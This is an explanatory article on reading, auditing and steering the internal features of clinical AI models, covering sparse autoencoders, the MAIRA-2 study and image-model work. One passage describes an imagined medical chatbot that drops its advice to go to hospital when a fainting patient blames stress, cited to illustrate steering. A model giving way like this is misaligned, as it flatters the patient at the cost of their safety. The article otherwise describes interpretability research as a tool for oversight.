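# Monitoring, auditing and steering clinical AI models through their internal features

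## Clinical models and what can be read inside them

A clinical model is an AI model that reads or writes medical text, images or records for use in care. It computes many intermediate numbers that users don't see as it turns an input into an output. Researchers can now read some of what those numbers encode, and can change them while the model runs. Hospitals might one day use these methods to catch a wrong answer before it reaches a patient, to find out what a model relies on, or to correct what it writes. The evidence so far comes mostly from retrospective experiments, which use cases already on file, and from open models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download.

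### What clinical models do

The oldest type of clinical model estimates risk. ASTP (2025), the technology-policy office of the US health department, defines predictive AI as software that uses statistics and machine learning to classify patients or give them a risk score, such as their risk of returning to hospital soon after discharge. ASTP reports that 71% of US hospitals had such a tool in their electronic record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Some of these tools are short formulas with little inside to read, while others are large networks. Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, has announced a family of large models called Curiosity. According to the trade site HIT Consultant, these models were trained on anonymised patient records to predict the course of a patient's care.

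Models that write text came later and have spread fast. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a 2024 survey of 2,174 US hospitals, which found that 31.5% already used generative AI inside the record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Drafting replies to patient messages is a typical use. At BJC HealthCare and the Washington University School of Medicine in St Louis, clinicians receive more than 5 million messages a year. According to WashU IT, an Epic tool reads the incoming message, looks up relevant parts of the record and drafts a reply, which a member of the care team always reviews and then edits, approves or discards.

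The drafts vary in quality. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of them and reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used before sending. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing where each reply came from. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while two systems managed by the institution, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The study did not measure patient outcomes, so a high rating does not prove that a reply is safe.

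Clinical models also summarise charts and draft radiology reports. Epic says its own summaries are used over 16 million times a month. Drafting a report requires a vision-language model, which takes images and text and writes text. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* examines a set-up in which the radiologist checks and edits the draft, much as a senior doctor does with a trainee's report. The checks should cover hallucination, which is output that states something the input or the facts do not support. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three chest radiologists graded five such models against human reports on four criteria, including hallucination.

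A clinician checking a model's draft has only the draft and the patient's record, which don't show how the model produced the draft from the record.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A patient might write to a clinic, "My jaw has been a little achy since breakfast and I'm oddly sweaty. Probably slept badly. Can it wait until Thursday?" Jaw pain with sweating can be a sign of a heart attack, but the message doesn't sound urgent.

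A language model first splits this message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between positions in the text, so the numbers at "sweaty" can depend on "jaw". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the list at each position separately. A transformer can process images and health records in the same way once software has split them into pieces, such as small squares of an X-ray or single entries in a chart.

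An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of input, such as a token. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per list produces about 131,000 numbers for every token, not counting the intermediate steps inside each layer.

The layers of a transformer add to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of one layer in a form that comes down to this:

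h_new = h_old + a + m

Here h_old is the list of numbers that arrives at the layer for one token, a is what the attention module adds, and m is what the MLP adds after reading h_old + a. The equation leaves out a rescaling step. Every layer reads this running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and adds to it. Information about "jaw" that an early layer added can therefore still be present twenty layers later, and a researcher can look for it at any layer.

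### Superposition and features

A neuron is a single number inside a layer. One neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, which makes a model harder to read than if each neuron responded to only one concept, such as chest pain or drug names. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, attribute this to models having too few neurons to give each concept its own. Under this proposed explanation, called superposition, a model encodes more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share them.

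Suppose an activation has only two numbers and has to carry three concepts, which are jaw pain, sweating and a request for an appointment. Each concept can have its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first number changes with all three concepts, so it can't show on its own which one is present, but the directions can still be told apart. To read a concept, we multiply the activation by the concept's direction, number by number, and add up the results. If jaw pain alone is present at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0), and jaw pain scores 2 while the other two concepts score −1. If jaw pain and sweating are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and each scores only 0.5, because each lowers the other's score by 0.5. Concepts can therefore share numbers as long as few are present at once. An activation with thousands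 of numbers can have a very large number of directions that hardly interfere with each other.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed meanings can arise even in a network that has enough neurons for every concept, so finding such neurons does not prove superposition. A second reason to look beyond single numbers applies at least in the residual stream, where no operation treats the individual numbers as special. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a concept to line up with one of them.

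Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that tend to be active when a particular concept is present. The multiply-and-add score above measures how active a feature is. Researchers can find features by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, on examples that people have labelled. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The survey by Barez and colleagues defines features more strictly and requires that changing one also change the model's behaviour in the matching way. It also lists concepts that models do not store as straight directions, so treating concepts as directions is a useful approximation for only some of them.

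### Monitoring, auditing and steering

Suppose the model drafts a reassuring reply telling the patient with the aching jaw to rest, take a painkiller and come in on Thursday. Suppose also that researchers have found a feature that tends to be active when a message describes a possible heart attack. They could use this feature in several ways.

Monitoring means reading internal signals on each case while the model is in use and flagging cases for review. Here, software would compute the feature's score for every incoming message. The jaw message scores above a threshold, so the software holds back the draft and passes the message to a nurse. This doesn't change the model's answer, but it gets a person to look at the message sooner. A flag is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, recommends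 a clear escalation route for patient messages.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a monitor performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. When emergencies are rare, even a fairly specific monitor produces mostly false alarms. For example, if 20 of 1,000 messages describe emergencies, a monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 16 of the emergencies and 98 of the 980 harmless messages. The nurse receives 114 flags, and only about one in seven is an emergency.

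A third measure, the AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose two emergencies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless messages score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The emergency scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an emergency and a harmless message, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, cite a chest X-ray classifier that reached 0.93 on CheXpert, a public image collection. A hospital still has to choose a threshold. In the example above, flagging every message that scores above 0.35 catches both emergencies but raises one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.7 avoids the false alarm but misses an emergency.

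Auditing means examining a model's internal signals over many cases to learn what it relies on. An auditor might run 5,000 old messages through the model and record which features are active when the draft urges immediate care. The auditor might find that the heart-attack feature hardly matters and that drafts turn urgent mainly when a feature for alarmed language ("terrible", "unbearable") is active. That would explain the soothing reply to the jaw message and suggest that other patients who play down their symptoms are also at risk.

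An audit needs stronger evidence than a monitor does. A monitor can be useful if its feature merely tends to accompany emergencies, even if the model doesn't use that feature. To show that the model relies on alarmed language, an auditor has to intervene on the feature that represents it, for instance by ablating it (setting it to zero) and seeing what changes. If the model's drafts stay just as urgent, either the correlation was misleading or the model has another way to reach the same answer.

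Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its output. The weights stay the same. The basic formula is

h' = h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the direction of the feature, α is a number that sets the strength, and h' is the activation that the next layer receives. In words: take what the model computed and add a set amount of the concept. With h = (1.0, −0.5, 2.0), v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 2, the result is h' = (2.2, 1.1, 2.0), and the feature's score rises from 0.2 to 2.2. A negative α pushes the other way. Applied to the jaw message with the heart-attack feature as v, steering might turn "see you on Thursday" into advice to call an ambulance.

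A common way to compute the direction v without a sparse autoencoder is to take the average activation over examples of wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of unwanted behaviour. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient blames stress. The developer writes pairs of sentences, one that holds to an assessment under pressure and one that gives way, records the activation at the last token of each, and averages the differences. The developer then adds the result to the residual stream at every step as the model generates its reply.

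Such an addition applies to every patient's message, so software that steers towards heart attacks also steers the message from a patient whose jaw aches after a visit to the dentist. Directions also tend to become less effective outside the kind of data that produced them, and according to the same survey, a plain written instruction in the prompt often works better than methods that intervene inside the model. Anyone who proposes steering for clinical use therefore has to show that it works better than such an instruction.

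### Heat maps and written reasoning

Clinicians already have other ways to explain a model's output. A heat map, or saliency map, colours the pixels or words that most influenced the output. One common method computes how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, and the widely used tools LIME and SHAP also score parts of the input. These maps show where the influential parts of the input are, but not what the model detected there. For example, a bright patch over the heart on a chest X-ray could mean that the model detected an enlarged heart or a pacemaker.

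Heat maps can also misidentify what drove an answer. Barez and colleagues review evidence that different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction, and that some methods' maps change when researchers alter the input in ways that have no effect on the model. They also cite methods that have proved insensitive to the model's parameters. These methods produce much the same map whatever the model has learned, so their maps cannot explain the model.

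Many language models can also write out their reasoning before or after an answer. This text is easier to follow than a list of features, and when it comes first it affects what follows, since the model computes each new token from the earlier ones. But the model generates this text token by token, as it does the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that the text matches the computation that produced the answer. Two models can behave identically but compute differently, so the same paragraph about symptoms could accompany an answer based on the symptoms in one model and on the patient's recorded race in the other.

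Features are useful because they are closer to the model's computation than written reasoning or the output of tools such as LIME, but a feature's label may be wrong, or the feature may play no part in producing the answer. Unlike those methods, features also require access to the model's activations, which must be read for monitoring and auditing and changed during a run for steering. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe a Brussels hospital that ran an open model, Qwen3-235B, on its own premises for a one-month pilot with 28 physicians. A hospital with this setup could in principle record activations, but one that receives only finished drafts from a vendor could not.

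## How features are extracted and named

A clinical model's activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers. A probe can detect a concept in them only if somebody has already labelled examples of that concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts thousands of features at once without labelled examples, and researchers then work out what each feature represents. This suits an audit, where nobody knows in advance what the model relies on. But the features may be poor, and researchers may give a good feature the wrong name.

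### Training a dictionary

Researchers first choose a layer, often one near the middle of the model, where earlier studies found the most abstract features. They run a large body of text or images through the model and save that layer's activation for each token. They then train the SAE on these activations, without changing the model.

Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation into one number per feature. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, a study of SAEs for medical text, write it as

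f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here x is the activation. Each row of W_enc holds the weights for one feature, and the encoder applies them to x with the same multiply-and-add step that scored jaw pain and sweating in the previous section. It then adds a constant for that feature from b_enc. The function σ sets most of the results to zero. Its simplest version, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The output f has one entry per feature.

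The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from those few active features:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature, sums the results and adds a constant, b_dec. The columns form the dictionary, which holds more directions than an activation has numbers, so concepts that share numbers in the activation can have separate entries.

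Training adjusts both halves to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its rebuilt version. S(f) is the sparsity penalty, for example the sum of all the feature strengths, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the network could combine thousands of directions to rebuild each activation, and no single direction would have to match a concept. The penalty pushes the network to use only a few. Researchers hope that the few directions used for a token match the concepts in it, but the loss does not measure whether a feature means anything to a doctor.

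### A worked example

In the two-number example from the previous section, the feature directions are (1, 0) for jaw pain, (−0.5, 0.87) for sweating and (−0.5, −0.87) for an appointment request. If the encoder uses these directions as its weights and all the constants are zero, it computes scores of 1.8, −0.6 and −1.2 for the activation (1.8, 0.35). ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so f = (1.8, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0). The second number should be 0.35 but is now 0, so the squared error is 0.35², or about 0.12. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, which brings the loss to about 0.30.

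The earlier activation with both symptoms at strength 1, (0.5, 0.87), scores only 0.5 on each feature, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), half of what went in. If the two symptoms usually appear together in the training text, training can reduce this error by turning the sweating feature to point along (0.5, 0.87), the direction of the pair. That feature then scores 1, and if the encoder keeps only the highest score, the decoder returns the activation exactly. The dictionary now has an entry for "jaw pain with sweating" but none for sweating alone. O'Neill and colleagues review an argument that sparsity penalties encourage this in real SAEs, which then learn common combinations instead of the concepts that make them up.

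### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

The main variants differ in how they limit the number of active features. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no separate penalty. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) uses this design to explain the results of medical text search. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features per token over a batch, so some tokens can use more than others.

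A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and keeps the full value of any score above it. This avoids understating how strongly a feature is present, which happens when a penalty on the sum of strengths pulls every active feature towards zero. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.6 would have set both symptoms in the second activation to zero.

A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together. A small group of features must reconstruct the activation by itself, and so must each larger group that contains it. This design addresses feature splitting, in which one broad concept breaks up into many narrow features. According to *Glyph* (2026), which applies SAEs to clinical data, standard TopK dictionaries tend to capture fine detail and neglect the broader concepts in the clinical hierarchy. A dictionary might, for instance, have ten features for kinds of catheter and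 none for catheters in general.

### What a dictionary leaves out

An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly. One measure of the loss is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for an exact reconstruction and falls as the errors grow. Researchers can also feed the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how much worse it predicts text. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, with a 16-million-feature SAE inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Smaller clinical models can lose less. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) describes dictionaries for a 110-million-parameter model that assigns billing codes to hospital notes, and the model performed almost as well with rebuilt activations as with the originals.

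A dictionary can also lack a feature for a concept that the model clearly represents. In another case cited by O'Neill and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features covered only about 60% of them. An auditor who finds no feature for a patient's race therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent race. There is also no single correct dictionary. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn substantially different features.

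### The MAIRA-2 study

The fullest published account of these steps on a clinical model is Microsoft Research's *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025). It examines MAIRA-2, an open vision-language model that drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report. MAIRA-2 takes a frontal image and, where available, a side view, the previous image and report, and the reason for the examination. Its language model has 32 layers and 7 billion parameters.

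The team ran 158,555 studies from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports from one US hospital, through the model and saved the activations at layer 15. Each image takes up 1,369 tokens, and a study can include three images. The team discarded the fixed instructions and kept only the last token of each image, because at earlier tokens the model has processed only part of the image. In one example, this cut 4,348 tokens to 176. The full collection yielded 34.7 million activations of 4,096 numbers each. Many came from the radiologist's findings, which the team included in the input, so these activations reflect how the model processes a human-written report, not how it generates one.

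The team trained a Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK on these activations. It had 16,384 features, four times the number of dimensions in an activation, and an average of 256 were active per token. A dictionary four times larger reconstructed the activations more accurately, but naming its features would have needed many more calls to a language model. The team also reports that it mistakenly reversed the order of the nested groups, so that the largest group was innermost, and believes this made the features slightly harder to interpret.

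Naming 16,384 features by hand would have taken too long, so the team used automated interpretation, in which a language model names each feature from examples that activate it. GPT-4o received 50 samples per feature, half from the top tenth of that feature's activations and half in which the feature was inactive. Each sample showed the text up to the token in question, the next 100 characters and the activation strength on a scale from 0 to 9. The team asked GPT-4o for the shortest explanation that fitted the pattern. They replaced each X-ray with a placeholder word because they doubted that GPT-4o could read the images reliably. Adding the findings section as a description of the image did not increase the number of interpretable features.

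To calculate a name's detection score, the team gave GPT-4o the name and new samples, and asked whether the feature would be active in each sample. Each feature had up to 200 samples, from patients whose records were not used in naming. Where the data allowed, half the samples came from the top fifth of the feature's activations, and the other half were samples in which the feature was inactive. The team could name and score 16,299 features.

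Only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, while 7,500, or 46%, scored below 0.5. The best names were for specific things, such as chest tubes, surgical clips, a twisted or calcified aorta, and the use of "however" to introduce a possible problem. Most of the weak names were generic. GPT-4o gave 17 features the same description, a comparison of current and earlier images, with a score of 0.50. One feature was active on 99.3% of samples, and its name scored 0.40. Even among the 61 features above 0.85, there were seven apparent duplicates, including two for a raised diaphragm.

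### What the detection score measures

The detection score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "active" predictions that are right. Recall is another name for sensitivity, here the share of active samples that the judge finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose GPT-4o, given a feature's name, answers "active" for 90 of 100 active samples and 30 of 100 inactive ones. Precision is then 90/120, or 0.75, recall is 0.90, and F1 is 0.82.

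A vague name can score above 0.5, the F1 that coin flips produce and that Bouzid and colleagues treat as the level of random guessing. If the name is so vague that the judge answers "active" for every sample, recall is 1 and precision is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67. F1 reaches 0.75 if the judge labels all 100 active samples and 66 of the 100 inactive ones as active. Recall was consistently higher than precision in the study, a sign that the names were too broad. Some of the 288 best features may therefore have looser names than their scores suggest.

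The score also doesn't reflect how rare a feature is, because it is computed on balanced samples. One of the features for a raised diaphragm scored 0.97 but was active on only 159 of 500,000 samples. A name that fit 90% of a feature's active samples and 5% of the inactive ones would have an F1 of 0.92. For a feature this rare, that name would fit about 143 active samples and 25,000 inactive ones across the full 500,000. An auditor who used the feature to detect raised diaphragms would then miss most of the samples that fit the name. The score also covers only strong activations, so the feature might represent something else when it is weakly active.

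A feature can also score highly because its examples share a spelling. In the medical dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues, a feature that GPT-4o-mini named "Lapse Feature" scored 0.97. Its examples were a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, which share the word "prolapsed" but have little in common medically.

A feature with a low score may still be meaningful. A judge that sees only text would miss a feature for a faint shadow in one corner of an image. According to the paper, a model that can read X-rays might find more interpretable features. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the names, so both steps could miss the same things.

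Bouchacourt and Brison tested feature names with judges other than the model that wrote them. Their SAE works on embeddings, single lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text, and MedGemma, a small medical language model, named its features. When two other language models repeated the prediction task, their answers still tracked the real activations. Five medical experts then did the task for 30 features, with one passage per feature, and their averaged answers were right for 27. But the researchers drew those features from the 60 with the highest scores, so the result shows that clinicians can use the best names, not how well they would do with typical ones. A list of each feature's most characteristic words predicted activation about as well as the written names did.

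An accurate name still doesn't show that the model uses the feature, so the MAIRA-2 team also tried steering.

### Steering MAIRA-2

Bouzid and colleagues added the direction of a single feature to the activation at layer 15, for every token and at every step of text generation. They tried strengths from 1 to 100 and chose 10 to add a concept and −10 to suppress it, which visibly changed the output without pushing the activations too far from their usual range. They selected 67 features that seemed most likely to work for steering. Most had detection scores above 0.85, and the team added frequently active features by hand because early results suggested that these steered better.

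The team then generated reports for 7,906 X-ray studies with and without each intervention. GPT-4o compared the two versions of each report and gave two scores between 0 and 1. The on-target score measured how far the report had moved towards the named concept, and the off-target score measured how much else had changed. Any score above 0.1 counted as a change. The instructions to GPT-4o defined the off-target score ambiguously, first as how far the rest of the report stayed unchanged and then as a scale on which 1 means strong change. The ten worked examples in the prompt presumably made clear which was meant.

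Off-target changes outnumbered on-target ones. Across all features, about 35% of cases showed no observable change. The highest share of reports with only on-target changes was 11.3%, for a feature representing clear lungs. With the feature for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, 27.4% of reports changed both on and off target. With the features for rib fractures, scoliosis and telephoned results, more than half the reports had off-target changes and almost none had on-target changes.

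Four of the published examples, all at strength 10, show what these scores can mean in a report.

| Feature | What changed in the report | On-target score | Off-target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings described without comparison to earlier images | References to the earlier image disappeared | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Pleural effusion | A small effusion appeared, and a possible infection became a less likely one | 1.0 | 0.2 |
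| Results notified by telephone | A collapsed lung and a second effusion appeared | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Clear lungs | A new opacity, possibly pneumonia, became "The lungs are clear" | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The last example counts as a complete success because the report moved towards the concept and nothing else changed. That change also removed the mention of a possible pneumonia. The judge was not given the X-ray, so its scores measure control over the text, not whether the steered report is more accurate.

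Some of the failures have innocent explanations. If a report already describes fluid around both lungs, adding the effusion feature should change nothing. Effusions also often occur with partial lung collapse, so a report that gains one finding may plausibly gain the other. Neither explains why a report gains a collapsed lung when the steering target is a telephone call. Bouzid and colleagues say in their conference poster that steering has low success rates and sometimes causes adverse effects.

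Features that steered well in one direction tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the on-target results. More frequent features also steered somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.40. The paper suggests that this is because the model has learned common concepts more thoroughly. If so, steering would be least reliable for rare findings, which a draft report may be most likely to get wrong.

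### Borrowed and purpose-trained dictionaries

The MAIRA-2 team trained its dictionary on the clinical model's own activations, which requires access to the model, suitable patient data and considerable computing power. Naming the features takes more than 3 million further judgements, at 200 samples for each of 16,299 features. Reusing an existing dictionary takes much less work. Many clinical models are general models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on medical data. If someone has published a dictionary for the general model, researchers can apply it to the clinical one.

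Google has published such dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters, including versions adapted to the chat models. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the 4-billion-parameter model shows how to load one in a few lines of code. Language models have named many of the features. A borrowed dictionary can fail if it was trained on general text or if the model has changed since then.

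O'Neill and colleagues studied how the training text affects a dictionary when the model stays the same. They trained JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, mostly from examinations. These dictionaries explained 15–20% more variance than Google's general ones. Their features had names such as infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while examples from the general dictionary included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". General text rarely mentions mononucleosis, so a dictionary of limited size gains little from an entry for it.

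The size of this advantage is uncertain because the researchers named and scored features on the same medical collection they had used to train their own dictionaries. Exam questions are also tidier than hospital notes. The paper also claims better steering but reports no steering results.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) tested how fine-tuning changes a model's feature activations. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four non-medical tasks and ran the original and fine-tuned versions through the same borrowed dictionary. He compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. After 2,000 examples of a logical inference task, the raw activations at layer 22 still had a similarity of 0.960, but the similarity of the feature activations had fallen to 0.557.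 At layer 7, the similarity of the feature activations fell less, to 0.874.

Chopra interprets the drop as a real change in what the model represents, but part of it could come from the dictionary, since a small shift in an activation can push a feature across its threshold and switch it on or off. Either explanation is a problem for an auditor. If a feature for chest pain stops activating after fine-tuning, the model may have stopped representing chest pain, or may represent it in a direction that the old dictionary doesn't contain. The experiment used a small model, and a clinical developer may fine-tune for much longer. MAIRA-2, for example, was trained on 511,000 samples.

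Pruning, which removes weights to make a model cheaper to run, does less damage to a dictionary's fit. It could be useful to a hospital with limited hardware. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that Google's dictionary for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model and 2.4% after a careful method had removed half the weights. With a cruder method, the figure was 7.7%. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), a dictionary trained on the original Gemma 2 2B performed almost as well on a pruned version as one trained from scratch on that version. These results are weak evidence about medical fine-tunes, because fine-tuning is meant to change what a model does and pruning is not.

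Before relying on a borrowed dictionary, researchers can run the same reconstruction test on the clinical model with clinical text. If the result is poor, they have reason not to use the dictionary. Even a good result shows only that the directions still fit. The names need a separate check because language models wrote them from other text. In the experiments of Bouchacourt and Brison, the correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.44 on the collection that had supplied the names, but between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other medical collections, with the same embedding model and dictionary. The mismatch is greater for names written from general text, some of which prove wrong on clinical notes.

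Training on the clinical model's own activations reduces these problems only for data like those in the training set. Microsoft Research's *Model Card for MAIRA-2-SAE* restricts the dictionary to research use and warns that it may reconstruct activations poorly on other X-ray collections, including some that were used to train MAIRA-2. The dictionary's features were all learned from X-rays of patients at one US hospital, so another hospital would have to repeat the reconstruction test and the check of feature names on its own X-rays.

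## Features in models of medical images and health records

Many clinical models do not take ordinary text as input. A skin-cancer classifier takes a photograph, and a model that predicts deaths in intensive care may take only coded events, such as test results and prescriptions. Researchers can still train an SAE on the activations of these models in the usual way, but each activation covers a different amount of the input than in a text model, and researchers name the features differently.

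For image models, researchers often use a single embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole image, instead of one activation per token. A feature of that embedding can indicate that an X-ray shows a pacemaker, but not where it is. Naming these features is also harder because an image has no surrounding words to give a language model, so researchers have to rely on written reports that accompany the images or on a second model that can read images.

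### Chest X-rays

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) describes SAE-Rad, an early system that writes radiology reports from named image features. The team passed 239,931 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR through Rad-DINO, an existing image model, and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the embeddings. The SAE's dictionary had 49,152 features, 64 times the number of dimensions in an embedding. For each feature, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the radiologists' reports on the images that activated it most strongly, and described what they had in common. For a new X-ray, the system collects the descriptions of all features that activate above a threshold, and Claude, which needs no fine-tuning, turns them into a findings section.

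The team compared SAE-Rad with MAIRA-2, the open model CheXagent, and a baseline that copies the report of the most similar training image. RadFact uses a language model to check whether each sentence in one report is supported by the other. The 14-finding score averages F1 across common chest findings, and BLEU-4 measures overlap in wording.

| System | RadFact F1 | 14-finding F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
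| Copied report | 30.0 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 | 1.9 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 23.1 |

SAE-Rad is better at naming findings than at matching the reference report sentence by sentence. On RadFact, the sentence-level measure, its score is closer to the copied report's than to MAIRA-2's. The paper says SAE-Rad achieves 89.9% of MAIRA-2's performance, which is consistent with the average of four finding-based scores, but on the 14-finding score in the table it achieves 82%. The team took MAIRA-2's scores from its developers' paper instead of rerunning the model. In a small reader study, one radiologist corrected 165 sentences from 30 reports by the three other systems. SAE-Rad's sentences needed 7% fewer edits and had almost half the rate of errors in the "significant" category.

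Abdulaal and colleagues call their method verifiably faithful to the image model. A reviewer who doubts a mention of a dialysis catheter can look up the feature behind it and the X-rays that activate it most. But a language model wrote both the feature's description and the final report, and either step can introduce an error. The descriptions are also limited to what radiologists wrote in their reports. If a feature responds to the image quality of portable scanners, and most of those scans come from intensive care, Claude, the language model that describes the features, might label it as breathing tubes. The team found that doubling the dictionary to 128 times the embedding's length lowered RadFact F1 from 33.8 to 32.2, and they suggest that reports may lack the detail needed to describe very fine features.

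The team also tested some features using generated images. They trained an image generator to redraw an X-ray from its embedding, then raised or lowered a single feature and redrew the X-ray. In the two published examples, changing one feature added or removed a pacemaker, and changing the other enlarged or shrank the heart. This is better evidence that those two features are named correctly than a language model's description, but it doesn't show how the other features behave.

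### When one model checks another

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) named features from the images themselves. They trained an SAE on MedCLIP, a model that matches chest X-rays to reports. Each embedding has 512 numbers and the dictionary has 8,192 features, about 30% of which were never active. For each feature, MedGemma, the medical model that Bouchacourt and Brison used on text, was given 30 X-rays and named the concept they shared. Fifteen were the X-rays that activated the feature most strongly, and fifteen came from the middle of its activation range. MedGemma then used the name to classify 30 images that activated the feature and 30 that did not as matching or not matching.

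Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task. The team lists 21 distinct names with an accuracy of at least 70%, compared with two for the original MedCLIP numbers. The most accurate name, at 82%, describes severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air. Nine of the 21 names mention oedema (fluid build-up), four describe an effusion on the right side, and two describe a normal X-ray, so the list covers fewer than 21 separate concepts.

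The comparison of 21 with two is also biased towards the SAE, because it has sixteen times as many features to test. A judge that guesses on 60 images gets 42 or more right about once in 750 attempts, so about eight of the roughly 5,700 active features would pass by luck. The team ran a better control by shuffling the names among the features, and accuracy fell. Its accuracy curves account for the different numbers of features and still show an advantage for the SAE at the top end, though their overall shapes are similar.

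The shuffled control shows that the names carry some information about the images, but not that the names are medically correct. MedGemma both named the features and checked the names, as GPT-4o did for Bouzid and colleagues. If MedGemma can't tell oedema from infection on an X-ray, it may call a group of cloudy lungs "oedema" and later pick out cloudy lungs when asked for oedema, so a wrong name would still get high accuracy. A check by a different model would help only if that model makes different mistakes, and the paper calls for validation by medical experts.

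The team also used CheXpert's own labels to measure how widely each feature's correlations spread over 14 classes, a check that doesn't rely on MedGemma. The measure, entropy, is 0 for a feature that correlates with only one class and about 3.8 for one that correlates equally with all 14. SAE features averaged 2.25 and the original MedCLIP numbers 2.38, equivalent to an even spread over 4.8 and 5.2 classes. By this measure, a typical SAE feature is hardly more specific than a typical MedCLIP number, even though the team chose this SAE from several candidates because it had the lowest entropy on the same images.

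### CT and MRI scans

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) asked how much of an image model's usefulness a few features can preserve. They computed embeddings of 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans with three models: BiomedParse, which was built for medicine; DINOv3, a general-purpose model; and an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They trained Matryoshka SAEs in 32 configurations on each model's embeddings.

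The best SAE for BiomedParse explained 94.1% of the variance (R² = 0.941). The team then trained classifiers on the features to recognise anatomy. BiomedParse had an AUROC of 0.907 with the full embedding and about 0.80 with only ten features (87.8% of the full score). DINOv3 went from 0.912 to about 0.75 (82.4%).

These percentages overstate how much the features recover, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. A classifier that ignored the image would reach 55% of BiomedParse's score. Counting only the AUROC above 0.5, ten features recover about 73% of the full embedding's performance for BiomedParse and about 61% for DINOv3.

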